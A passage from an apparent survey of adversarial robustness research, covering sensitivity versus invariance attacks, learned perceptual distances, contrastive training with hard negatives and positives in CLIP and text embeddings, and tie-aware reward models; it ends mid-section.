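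The pattern holds beyond CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a standard network's sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. Robust networks again had smaller sets. CLIP's sets were as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

The researchers propose that these huge sets explain sensitivity attacks. If the "cat" set passes close to every image, an attacker can move any image into it with a small change. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid in D dimensions, each dimension that the set lacks adds about 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for a set of very low dimension, but about 50 for one that extends in every direction. Real networks showed the same trend.

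Two features of the method make the size of the effect uncertain. First, a million images of uniform random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The search starts from noise and a standard network soon becomes confident, so its samples may be almost unchanged noise. The ratio would then partly measure how far the search had to move from its starting point. Second, the fixed 90% confidence threshold is stricter for robust networks. They typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to test images that they classify correctly, so the threshold excludes many ordinary photographs of the class. Even so, accepting noise as a cat with 90% confidence is excessive invariance, and robust training appears to reduce it.

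### A smaller set with thicker walls

Robust training can shrink the set of images that a network classifies as a 3 and still make the network miss a change from 3 to 5. A standard network's region for "3" may include vast areas of noise but end very close to a real 3 in some direction, so a change that no viewer would notice can alter the label. A robust network may exclude the noise but extend its region for "3" some distance in every direction around each real 3. If a readable 5 lies within that distance, the network classifies it as a 3.

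This extra thickness would barely change the participation ratio. On CIFAR-10, images in a ball of radius 8/255 around a photograph differ from it by at most about 0.03 in each pixel, far less than pixels differ between photographs. A lower ratio therefore does not show that the network responds to changes of class inside the ball.

Invariance in a network's inner layers is different from invariance in its final answer. Engstrom and colleagues' results on logits suggest that when a 3 is changed into a 5, a robust network's score for "5" can rise while its answer stays "3", because the score for "3" is still the highest. The metamers and the stretched pictures mostly concern the values that a network computes, while the invariance attacks on digits concern its final answer near a particular image.

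Tramèr and colleagues expected the tradeoff to appear in other image tasks once networks became strongly robust on them. That condition is only partly met. In Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 network was one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, with 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. For most CIFAR-10 images, a change of that size is too small to reach another class. Tramèr and colleagues also suggested that two defences designed for robustness at 32/255 may be excessively invariant, because changes of that size can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another.

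## Can a distance that agrees with human labels be learned?

An aligned distance places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Such a distance would remove the conflict between the two attacks, because a ball around an image could include its whole class without including images from any other.

### The lemma and its proof

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier f with f(x) = O(x) for every input. They do this by showing how to turn either one into the other.

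Suppose first that someone has an aligned distance for handwritten digits. They take one labelled example of each digit, ten images in all. Given a new image that people read as a 3, they measure its distance to each of the ten. By the definition of alignment, the example of a 3 must be closer than the other nine, so the nearest example gives the right label. This works for every readable digit, however oddly someone has drawn it. Ten labelled images would therefore be enough to classify all of them perfectly. (The printed proof takes a longer route through infinite sequences and claims a strict inequality between two limits that could be equal, but the direct argument doesn't need it.)

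Now suppose that someone has a perfect classifier f. They can define

dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise

Images of the same class are at distance 0 and images of different classes at distance 1, so this distance is aligned.

The lemma implies that finding a perfectly aligned distance is no easier than building a perfect classifier, because the distance and one example per class would already form such a classifier. But the lemma doesn't rule out a distance that is right most of the time.

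The same constructions relate the accuracy of a distance to the accuracy of a classifier. Suppose a distance places an image closer to the right class's example than to any given wrong class's example 99% of the time. With ten classes, the nearest-example classifier errs only if at least one of nine comparisons fails, so it is right at least 91% of the time. Conversely, a classifier that is 99% accurate on every class gives a 0/1 distance that orders at least 97% of comparisons correctly, because each comparison involves three images and each has a 1% chance of being misclassified.

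These are averages over ordinary images, and an attacker would search for the exceptions. But a defence within a radius needs less than full alignment. The ball around each real image has to include the harmless changes an attacker might make and exclude changes of class, but some 3s can still be farther from a given 3 than some 5s are.

### What dataset triplets leave out

A model trained with a triplet loss could learn a distance that agrees with human labels only if the triplets show which changes to an image alter its label. The triplet defences described earlier use images from the dataset and attacked copies that keep the original label. Training on these can lead a model to rely on the same overly-robust features as ordinary adversarial training does.

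The artificial task of Tramèr and colleagues shows why. The first feature, x₁, determines the true label. The second, x₂, matches that label on 95.5% of the dataset, and small changes cannot flip x₂. The table compares two embeddings, sign(x₁) and sign(x₂), by how often each places the positive closer to the anchor than the negative, assuming the dataset's labels are correct.

| Triplets used | sign(x₁) | sign(x₂) |
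|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | 100% | 87% |
| Positives attacked within a radius of 0.4 | 100% | 87% |
| Positives attacked within a radius of 0.99 | 0% | 87% |
| Negative is the anchor, altered so that its true label changes | 100% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.99, the attack can change a positive's true label while the loss still treats it as a positive, so training favours the wrong embedding. At smaller radii, training favours the right embedding, but sometimes only slightly. If x₂ matched the label on 99.5% of the dataset, sign(x₂) would satisfy 98.5% of the unaltered triplets, and a network might learn sign(x₂) instead if x₁ were harder to learn.

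The last row separates the two embeddings completely, but someone must label the altered input to determine whether it belongs among the negatives. Labels for unusual digits, such as grey or tilted 3s, would also show how far an image can change and keep its class.

Tramèr and colleagues collected about 2,000 labels for altered digits. Researchers who study perceptual similarity have collected hundreds of times as many human judgements, but they asked people which images look alike, not which class an image belongs to.

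### Distances trained on human choices

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS, the learned measure that Addepalli and colleagues used, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They showed people a small image patch and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. Their dataset, BAPPS, contains 484,000 of these choices, plus about 29,000 judgements from a separate test in which people said whether two patches were the same.

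LPIPS passes both patches through a network trained for another task, such as classification. At each position in several layers, it rescales the network's values to unit length, multiplies them by learned weights and takes the squared difference between the two patches. It then averages these squared differences over positions and sums the averages over layers. In the simplest version, the human choices determine only the learned weights that multiply the rescaled values, and there are 1,472 of these for one standard network.

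Averaged over six test sets, two people agreed 73.9% of the time. The L_2 norm agreed with a person's choice 63.2% of the time, and a distance based on the values of AlexNet, an early image classifier, agreed 68.9% of the time even without learned weights. Guessing would score 50%. A metric could score higher than a typical person by always picking the majority's choice. If four people out of five prefer one copy, such a metric scores 80%, but two people drawn at random agree only 68% of the time.

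Learning the weights added between 0.3 and 1.5 points on the outputs of real image-processing programs. Retraining the whole network on the judgements gave worse results on those outputs than learning only the weights. Most of the agreement therefore came from what the networks had learned for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks that classified better tended to agree more with people, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which the relation could be negative.

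Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that meaning would influence people's choices less, but a metric meant to track changes of class needs that influence. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) used whole synthetic images that differ in, for example, pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects. Its dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets, according to *DiffSim* (2024).

DreamSim concatenates the embeddings of three large networks and measures the angle between two images' concatenated embeddings. Its training uses a triplet loss in which people's choices, instead of class labels, decide which image is the positive and which is the negative. It agrees with people on 96.2% of NIGHTS test triplets. The figure is high partly because *DreamSim* aimed for judgements that are nearly automatic and shared by all observers.

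### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the L_p ball in adversarial training with a ball measured by LPIPS. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), minimises the average over the data of

max { L_ce(f(x′), y) : LPIPS(x, x′) ≤ ε }

The search for x′ follows the gradient to raise the loss and adds a penalty once x′ leaves the ball. One version computes LPIPS with a separate AlexNet, and the other uses the network being trained.

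The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack bends the image slightly, and the recolouring attack shifts its colours. The perceptual attack searches within an LPIPS ball.

| Training method | Unaltered | L_∞, 8/255 | L_2, 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four attacks | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L_∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
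| PAT, own network's LPIPS | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet's LPIPS | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

In the column for all four attacks, an image counts only if the network withstands every one. PAT did far better there, although it trained on none of the four. This addresses one half of the argument against fixed norms, that a ball small enough to be safe leaves out harmless changes such as bending. However, PAT was less accurate on unaltered images and under the L_∞ attack.

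Every attack in these experiments counts the original label as correct, so the results don't cover invariance attacks, which change the label a human would give. No published study appears to have tested perceptual adversarial training (PAT) on them. Tramèr and colleagues released their altered digits with the human labels, so a first test would need little more than a PAT network trained on MNIST.

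Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against human vision. They showed people an image and its attacked copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across attacks and radii, the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with the share of people who answered "different" (r = 0.94). A change that people can't see can't alter the class they see, so a ball that contained only invisible changes would be safe from invariance attacks. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is large for each image whose class has changed. The attacks in the study also weren't designed to change the class.

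A network that computes LPIPS from its own layers could also reinforce its insensitivity to some changes. For example, the earlier classifier rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, so an image of a 1 and the 4 that an attacker makes from it with grey strokes are identical after rounding. LPIPS computed from the later layers is therefore exactly 0. The 4 then lies inside every ball around the 1, and training labels it a 1. The failure would be less complete in an ordinary network, because its early layers would usually still respond to the new strokes. Using a separate AlexNet to compute LPIPS avoids this feedback, but the distance still misses changes that AlexNet doesn't detect.

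Neither version of PAT comes close to keeping predictions constant within its ball, with accuracies of only 2.1% and 9.8% under the perceptual attack. The proof that an invariance attack must exist therefore doesn't apply to most images. Such attacks may still exist, though, because on MNIST, networks became too invariant even to changes well beyond the radius where they were robust.

### Attacks on the metrics themselves

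Perceptual metrics are as easy to attack as the embeddings used for image retrieval. *R-LPIPS* (2023) showed that small L_∞ changes to an image can make LPIPS very large, and trained a more robust version on attacked patches. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked DreamSim by changing only the reference image in each triplet. DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 46.3% at an L_2 radius of 0.5, and to 0.9% at a radius of 2. Guessing would score 50%, so at the larger radius the attacker could choose DreamSim's answer almost every time.

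Their own metric, LipSim, comes with a proof. It uses a network h whose embedding can never move farther than the image does:

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

This network was trained first to imitate DreamSim and then on the human choices in NIGHTS. Suppose the reference is at distance 0.2 from one candidate and 0.3 from the other, and the candidates' embeddings are 0.5 apart. The guaranteed radius is the difference between the first two distances divided by the distance between the candidates' embeddings, or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. No change to the reference smaller than this can reverse which candidate the network places closer to it.

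One version of LipSim agreed with people on 82.9% of triplets. It was provably right on 66.4% of triplets under any perturbation within a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and on 23.5% within a radius of 108/255. Providing this guarantee lowers agreement by more than 13 points compared with DreamSim.

The guarantee also limits the LipSim distance according to the L_2 norm of the change, but only for small changes. All the embeddings have length 1, so the LipSim distance between an image and its altered copy is at most ‖δ‖²/2. A change of size 0.5 can produce a distance of at most 0.125, even if it alters the class. For changes larger than 2, the limit exceeds the largest possible distance and has no effect. Switching 20 pixels of a digit is a change of about 4.5, and replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple was a change of 19, so the guarantee allows LipSim to assign a large distance to either.

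Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, obtained much better results by starting from CLIP, which compares images with text. They adversarially trained its image encoder on ImageNet at an L_∞ radius of 4/255 and used the angle between embeddings as the distance. All the numbers below are for NIGHTS.

| Metric | No attack | L_∞, 4/255 | L_2, 3 |
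|---|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Robust CLIP, also trained on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training raised agreement with people for every version of CLIP tested, even without an attack. This fits earlier evidence that a robust network's internal activations match human perception better than an ordinary network's. The same training lowered accuracy on standard classification tasks. Under the L_∞ attack, the BAPPS agreement of the metric in the last row still fell from 74.7% to 29.2%.

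Croce and colleagues also tested a practical version of the classifier in the lemma's proof. To filter pornography, they gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled images from three categories. With a perfectly aligned distance, three labelled images would have been enough, one per category. A robust CLIP trained without labels recognised 92.2% of unsafe images, and 75.0% when an attacker changed them by up to 8/255 to make them seem safe. Ordinary CLIP fell from 91.6% to 4.2% under the same attack.

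All of these are sensitivity attacks. The training methods also assume that every image in a small L_∞ ball should keep its label or its original embedding, so a robust metric could still miss a change of class.

### Similar in what respect?

Even a metric that matched people's similarity judgements perfectly might not match their labels. If people are shown a 3, the same 3 with a few pixels changed to make it a 5, and another 3 in very different handwriting, they may well say that the 5 looks more like the original. A distance aligned with their labels must instead put the two 3s closer together. Zhang and colleagues raised the general problem in 2018 by asking whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle.

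Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, therefore collected about a million human judgements, each about a single aspect of similarity. People saw three images and picked the one that differed most in a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time, and guessing would give 33.3%. LPIPS, which can't take the aspect into account, scored 46.2%, and DreamSim scored 50.5%. The best general-purpose model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.4%. Their own metric, TPIPS, takes the aspect as a text prompt and scored about 64.7%.

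One could use a prompt such as "which digit is shown" to request the distance that a defence needs, but TPIPS doesn't separate aspects completely. When the prompt was the number of objects and the reference showed two ducks, it rated other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other things. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with people, not resistance to attack, and their images were not made by changing an image just enough to change its class.

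Testing alignment directly would require triplets like the one with the 3s, in which a small change alters the class and a large one does not. For photographs, the method in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) might supply them. It gradually edits an image towards a chosen class along a short path, with length measured using a robust network's activations. People would still have to label the results, and a search guided by one network's distance could miss class changes that the network doesn't respond to.

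## What happens when a model is trained on both kinds of attack?

Learned distances now resist sensitivity attacks fairly well, but researchers have hardly tested them on invariance attacks. A more direct approach is to train on both kinds of attack. An altered input whose true label has changed can serve as an ordinary example with its new label, or as a negative in a contrastive loss, which pushes its embedding away from the original's. Either way, the network learns to respond to the change. Ovalle and colleagues apparently did the opposite and pulled altered digits towards their sources.

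### Digits that people relabelled

Rauter and colleagues used the network design of Mądry and colleagues and altered MNIST digits with the automated attack of Tramèr and colleagues. Ten people labelled 500 of the altered digits, and the most common answer became each digit's label, so a 3 that had turned into a 5 was labelled a 5. Another 500 altered digits kept the original digit's label, called the "algorithm label", which is wrong whenever the attack succeeds.

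Some networks were trained on the altered digits only after ordinary or adversarial training. In simultaneous training, each step combined 1,000 fresh PGD attacks, at an L_∞ radius of 0.3, with the 500 digits that people had labelled. The tests used 100 PGD attacks and 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD attacks | Digits altered by hand |
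|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with algorithm labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with algorithm labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
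| Ordinary, then simultaneous training | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training had lowered the network's accuracy on the hand-altered digits by 22.1 points. Simultaneous training avoided more than half of that loss but lowered accuracy under PGD by 9.9 points. No network beat the undefended network's 80.0% on the hand-altered digits, so the 500 examples limited the damage from adversarial training but did not make the network more responsive than it had been at the start.

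Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often an attacker uses each attack. If a share ψ of all attacks are invariance attacks, the expected accuracy is

ψ × (accuracy on invariance attacks) + (1 − ψ) × (accuracy on sensitivity attacks)

Simultaneous training gives the best result when ψ lies between 0.430 and 0.898. With equal numbers of each attack, it reaches 75.0%, compared with 73.4% for adversarial training, which is a small lead on tests of about 100 images. (The exact number of images is unclear, because 57.9% and several other figures cannot be shares of 100.)

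Training on the two kinds of attack in sequence worked less well. When an adversarially trained network was then trained only on the altered digits, with human labels, its accuracy under PGD fell from 88.9% to 52.1%, because the later training did not penalize it for losing its earlier defence.

### Why the algorithm's labels did so much harm

With algorithm labels, the undefended network's accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. With human labels, the same procedure left accuracy at 95.0%, so the main cause of the drop must be the labels rather than the small number of examples.

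When an attack succeeds, training on the algorithm label directly trains the network to be excessively invariant, and accuracy on the hand-altered digits fell to 25.9%. Wrong labels don't fully explain the collapse on ordinary digits, because the adversarially trained network kept 92.0% accuracy after training on the same labels. One possible reason is that the undefended network already recognised most of the new digits, so the algorithm labels contradicted more of what it had learned. The adversarially trained network already tended more to give the old label. Rauter and colleagues did not test this explanation.

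Simultaneous training was also unstable, with scores rising and falling throughout. After 923 steps, the network reached 87% accuracy under PGD and 76% on the hand-altered digits. Compared with adversarial training, that is about 2 points worse on sensitivity attacks and 18 points better on invariance attacks, a much better tradeoff than the final network's. However, the researchers chose this step by looking at the test scores, and picking the best point on a fluctuating curve usually overstates the network's accuracy. To get a fair estimate, they would need to choose the stopping point using one set of attacks and measure accuracy on another.

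The gains are more convincing because an algorithm made the training digits and a person with an image editor made the test digits. The network therefore can't have succeeded just by recognising traces of the algorithm.

### Synonyms pulled closer, antonyms pushed away

Human labels are expensive for images, but with text a dictionary can supply many of the changes. Chen and colleagues replaced words with synonyms to make sensitivity attacks and with antonyms to make invariance attacks. Their main task was MNLI, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The synonym attack could replace any number of words, but the antonym attack only one. When testing antonyms, Chen and colleagues left out pairs in which the first sentence leaves the second open, since an antonym often wouldn't change that label.

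They first trained networks with SAFER, a certified defence that randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. As the synonym attack became less successful, the antonym attack became more successful. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects.

Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, keeps the ordinary loss on the original sentence x and adds a term for its altered copies. Let x_s be the copy with synonyms, x_a the copy with an antonym and d the distance between two embeddings. The pairwise version minimises

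−log f(y | x) + α d(x, x_s) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

where f(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the true label y. The middle term pulls the synonym copy towards the original, and the last pushes the antonym copy away until it is at least m from the original. The weights α and β set the strength of each. The triplet version combines the two distances:

−log f(y | x) + λ max(0, d(x, x_s) − d(x, x_a) + m)

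(The paper prints the first term of both losses without its minus sign.)

The distance runs from 0 to 1, and the best margin m was close to 1. With m = 1, the triplet term reaches zero only if the synonym copy coincides with the original and the antonym copy is as far away as possible. With the margin of 0.03 that Mao and colleagues used for images, training would stop separating the synonym and antonym copies much sooner.

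Neither loss requires the antonym copy's new label. Both require only that the label has changed, and Rauter and colleagues had to ask their ten labellers for more information than that.

The table shows results for RoBERTa, a language network related to BERT, on MNLI and on QQP, where the task is to spot duplicate questions. A2T is a form of ordinary adversarial training that uses synonyms. Lower attack success rates are better.

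| Training method | MNLI accuracy | MNLI, antonym success | MNLI, synonym success | QQP, antonym success | QQP, synonym success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 55.9% | 30.9% | 40.5% | 18.9% |
| A2T | 87.0% | 56.8% | 19.8% | 42.4% | 13.0% |
| SAFER | 86.2% | 67.2% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 4.9% |
| Balanced, pairwise | 87.2% | 38.7% | 27.3% | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Balanced, triplet | 87.4% | 33.0% | 27.5% | 13.0% | 16.9% |

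Compared with ordinary training, the triplet version reduced both failures on both tasks and barely changed accuracy. However, it gave up most of SAFER's defence against synonym attacks. On MNLI, it lowered the attack's success by only 3.3 points, compared with 20.9 for SAFER. With BERT, the triplet version kept more of the defence, about 42% of SAFER's reduction on MNLI and a third on QQP. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this loss and say they aimed for a better tradeoff. Results for BERT on two further tasks followed the same pattern.

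The A2T results complicate the case for a tradeoff. On MNLI, A2T cut the synonym attack's success by about a third or more for both networks, but changed the antonym attack's success by only one percentage point in either direction. For BERT on QQP, the antonym attack's success fell from 44.9% to 36.3%. These figures appear to come from single runs, but they suggest that a moderate defence against synonyms needn't make a network much more vulnerable to antonyms. SAFER defends more strongly against synonyms, but it clearly makes networks more vulnerable to antonyms.

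### What the antonym test can miss

Chen and colleagues assumed that substituting an antonym changes the label, without asking people to label the altered sentences. They give an example where the label doesn't change. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies that we should have some outdoor activities. Replacing "great" with "bad" doesn't change that, because the implication depends on the second half of the sentence. A network that keeps its answer is right, but the test counts the attack as successful.

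The test also measures only whether the answer changed. On MNLI, a network passes if its answer changes from "implies" to "leaves it open", even when the correct new answer is "contradicts". Some of the improvement could therefore come from networks learning to change their answers in response to antonyms without learning how the antonyms affect the sentence's meaning.

Little is known about how well the defence works against other kinds of change. It worked about as well on MNLI sentences from genres absent from training, but training drew its replacements from the same lists of synonyms and antonyms that the attacks searched. The researchers also tested a third kind of change, adding or removing "not". SAFER made networks more vulnerable to it on QQP but not significantly so on MNLI. They did not test it on the networks with balanced training, which would have shown whether learning from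 antonyms helps with negation.

### When every edit in training changes the meaning

Work on CLIP shows what can go wrong if training includes only one kind of change. CLIP compares captions with images, but it often misses small edits that make a caption wrong. Several groups had therefore trained it further with hard negatives, which are slightly edited captions that don't fit the image. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) used hard positives, captions with an equally slight edit that still fit, to test whether these networks had learned what the edits mean.

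Their test has 56,191 images, each with an original caption, a hard negative and a hard positive. About half the edits replace a word or phrase. For "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative is "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive is "cutting board near pan". The other half swap words. "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door" in the hard negative, and "the open door and the crouched cat" in the hard positive.

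A network passes the older test if it scores the original above the hard negative. To pass the new one, it must also score the hard positive above the hard negative. Kamath and colleagues call a network brittle on an image if it puts one correct caption above the hard negative and the other below. Guessing would give 50% on the older test, 33.3% on the new one and 33.3% brittleness. These are the results for replacements:

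| Network | Older test | New test | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| SVLC, trained on hard negatives | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM, trained on hard negatives and varied captions | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Kamath and colleagues, both kinds | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |

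DAC-LLM scored 26 points higher than CLIP on the older test but only 2 points higher on the new one. On 38.7% of images, it recognised the original caption but preferred a wrong caption to a correct rewording. This share is the gap between its two scores, and for CLIP it is 14.9%. Training on hard negatives had replaced many of the errors on original captions with errors on reworded ones.

The explanation is that every edited caption in the training data was wrong, so a network could get the right answer by detecting that a caption had been edited, without working out whether the edit made it wrong. DAC-LLM's average scores support this. They were 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for hard negatives and 0.131 for hard positives, so correct edits lowered the score slightly more than wrong ones did.

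To remove this shortcut, the researchers gave each of 591,753 captions a hard negative and a hard positive. The language model Llama 2 wrote the hard positives. After training on both kinds, CLIP's average scores were in the right order, at 0.232 for originals, 0.231 for hard positives and 0.220 for hard negatives.

Adding hard positives improved the score on the new test modestly, by 2.3 points for replacements and 0.6 for swaps, compared with training on hard negatives only. It also lowered the score on the older test by 4.9 points for replacements, so the network missed more of the wrong captions. Brittleness on swaps was 22.9%, still slightly above unmodified CLIP's 21.7%, while people got all the sampled swaps right.

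A network trained on hard positives without hard negatives scored 49.8% on the new test for replacements, against 58.0% for one trained on both. The edits in the first network's training never changed the meaning, so nothing trained it to respond to them.

Kamath and colleagues also argue that loose paraphrases make a network more oversensitive than minimal edits do. Their evidence is mixed. Adding paraphrases to SVLC's training lowered its brittleness on replacements from 39.9% to 29.8% and raised its brittleness on swaps by only 2 points. But SVLC's score on the new test for swaps fell from 61.6% to 45.4%.

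### More correct captions for each wrong one

Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained CLIP with several correct captions for each wrong one. They placed two unrelated pictures side by side and joined their captions. To make the wrong caption, a hard negative, they swapped one word between the two captions, which takes almost no effort. The correct captions included the two original captions in reverse order and other sentences about the same pictures. They trained only CLIP's text encoder.

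They measured the effect of each step with two benchmarks. SugarCrepe tests whether a model ranks the correct caption for an image above a hard negative. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption in different words, and the model must rank both above the negative. The last column shows the results when the model compares the captions with each other, without the image.

| Training | SugarCrepe, replacements | SugarCrepe++, replacements | SugarCrepe++, swaps | Captions only, replacements |
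|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 80.0% | 69.5% | 45.7% | 60.5% |
| Joined pictures, one correct caption | 81.9% | 69.8% | 49.3% | 66.7% |
| Hard negative added | 83.8% | 68.7% | 53.7% | 63.6% |
| More correct captions added | 81.9% | 74.2% | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| Full method | 84.0% | 75.6% | 61.1% | 60.1% |

The hard negative helped on SugarCrepe, but on SugarCrepe++ it helped only with swaps. The extra correct captions raised scores by more than 5 points on both parts of SugarCrepe++. The full method also pulls the two orderings of a caption together and alternates with ordinary CLIP training.

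The last column matters for anyone who wants a distance that agrees with human labels. Adding the extra captions made the network better at matching captions to images but much worse at telling which two captions mean the same thing. This is probably because the extra captions describe different details of a picture, so they all fit the image but differ in meaning. The full method recovered most of the loss, though it still did no better than unmodified CLIP on replacements.

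Hard negatives can change the picture as well as the caption. TripletCLIP, one of the methods that Peleg and colleagues compare, uses a diffusion model to generate a new picture for each hard negative. It did well on SugarCrepe++ replacements, at 73.5%, but fell below unmodified CLIP on swaps, and its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 54.8%. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) argues that training centred on individual concepts can teach CLIP-like networks how words combine without any hard negatives.

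These tests measure how often a network mishandles edits chosen in advance. None of them includes an attacker who searches for the worst edit, so a network that does well on average could still fail against one.

### Negation in text embeddings

Distances between text embeddings have the same misalignment as distances between images. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a sentence lies closer to its paraphrase or to a distractor that shares its words but not its meaning. It finds failures in both pretrained and instruction-tuned language models.

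Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used contrastive training to correct one part of the problem. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. For "I will go to school", the hedged version "I will probably go to school" is the positive example and "I will not go to school" is the negative example. A hedge changes the meaning a little, so the training only requires the hedged version to be closer to the original than the negated version is.

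Before training, the embedding model MPNet rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After training, it correctly rated the paraphrase as more similar (0.85) than the contradiction (0.39).

MPNet's average score on four tests of negation rose from 32.1 to 54.2. One test requires matching two contrasting queries to the right documents. The original MPNet got 8.1% of these pairs right, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to rank the documents the same way for both queries. The new version got 40.6%. The average over 56 general tasks fell from 58.8 to 57.1, with a larger fall in document search, from 43.1 to 35.8.

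Truong and colleagues also trained on each kind of pair separately. Negated sentences accounted for most of the gain on negation. Training on hedged sentences alone did not improve results on negation but preserved general ability, and that model beat the original MPNet on a smaller set of general tasks. Training on both kinds of pair together gave the best results on negation.

The gains can be much larger on a narrower task. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) looks at cases where the wrong answer shares nearly all its words with the anchor. Training with triplets raised accuracy on these cases from 42.7% to 97.2% with one loss and 98.0% with another.

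### Reward models that learn from ties

A reward model scores answers to a question, and developers use the scores to train language models. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. If the better answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. It is then too sensitive to length and may be too invariant to factual errors.

The two failures can occur separately. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines two models that score the steps of a worked solution. Both were largely invariant to style, since rewording a solution changed the scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. But many solutions with corrupted reasoning kept high scores, and one of the models often gave a high score to a solution that belonged to a different question.

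*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on both kinds of change. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. Each pair of original and rewritten answers has a label showing which is better. Other pairs have a tie label, which trains the reward model to give both answers the same score.

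Let Δ be the difference between the two scores and σ the function that turns it into a probability of preference. For a pair with a preference, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which falls as the better answer pulls ahead. For a tie, it is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences between tied answers.)

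The researchers' main method for creating ties pairs two answers with an unrelated question, without rewriting either answer. Neither answer helps with that question, so differences in length or style should not affect their scores. Pairing an answer with its paraphrase is a more obvious way to create a tie, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong.

The reward model, built on the language model Gemma-2-9B, chose the better answer in 87.8% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test. Ordinary training gave 81.2%, and the best earlier method in the comparison gave 82.5%. The new model was also more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that should not affect the choice. Every version trained with ties, including the one with paraphrases, did better than the version trained only on the quality-changing pairs. Srivastava and colleagues therefore found,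 as in the work on CLIP, that examples of changes that matter are more useful alongside examples of changes that don't.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses only changes that preserve meaning, and uses them to probe the reward model. If removing the formatting from a preferred answer greatly changes the reward model's score, the method gives that pair less weight in training. This raised a small model's accuracy on the hardest part of another benchmark from 41.3% to 50.0%. The other pairs still contain real differences in quality, so the reward model can learn what matters from this ordinary data. The method doesn't create new examples of small changes that should lower the score.

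### Why each kind of pair leaves a gap

A short calculation in *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) shows how the two attacks arise from one mismatch. Let ∇N be the direction in which the network's output rises fastest and ∇O the same for the oracle's. If the two differ, part of ∇O lies at right angles to ∇N:

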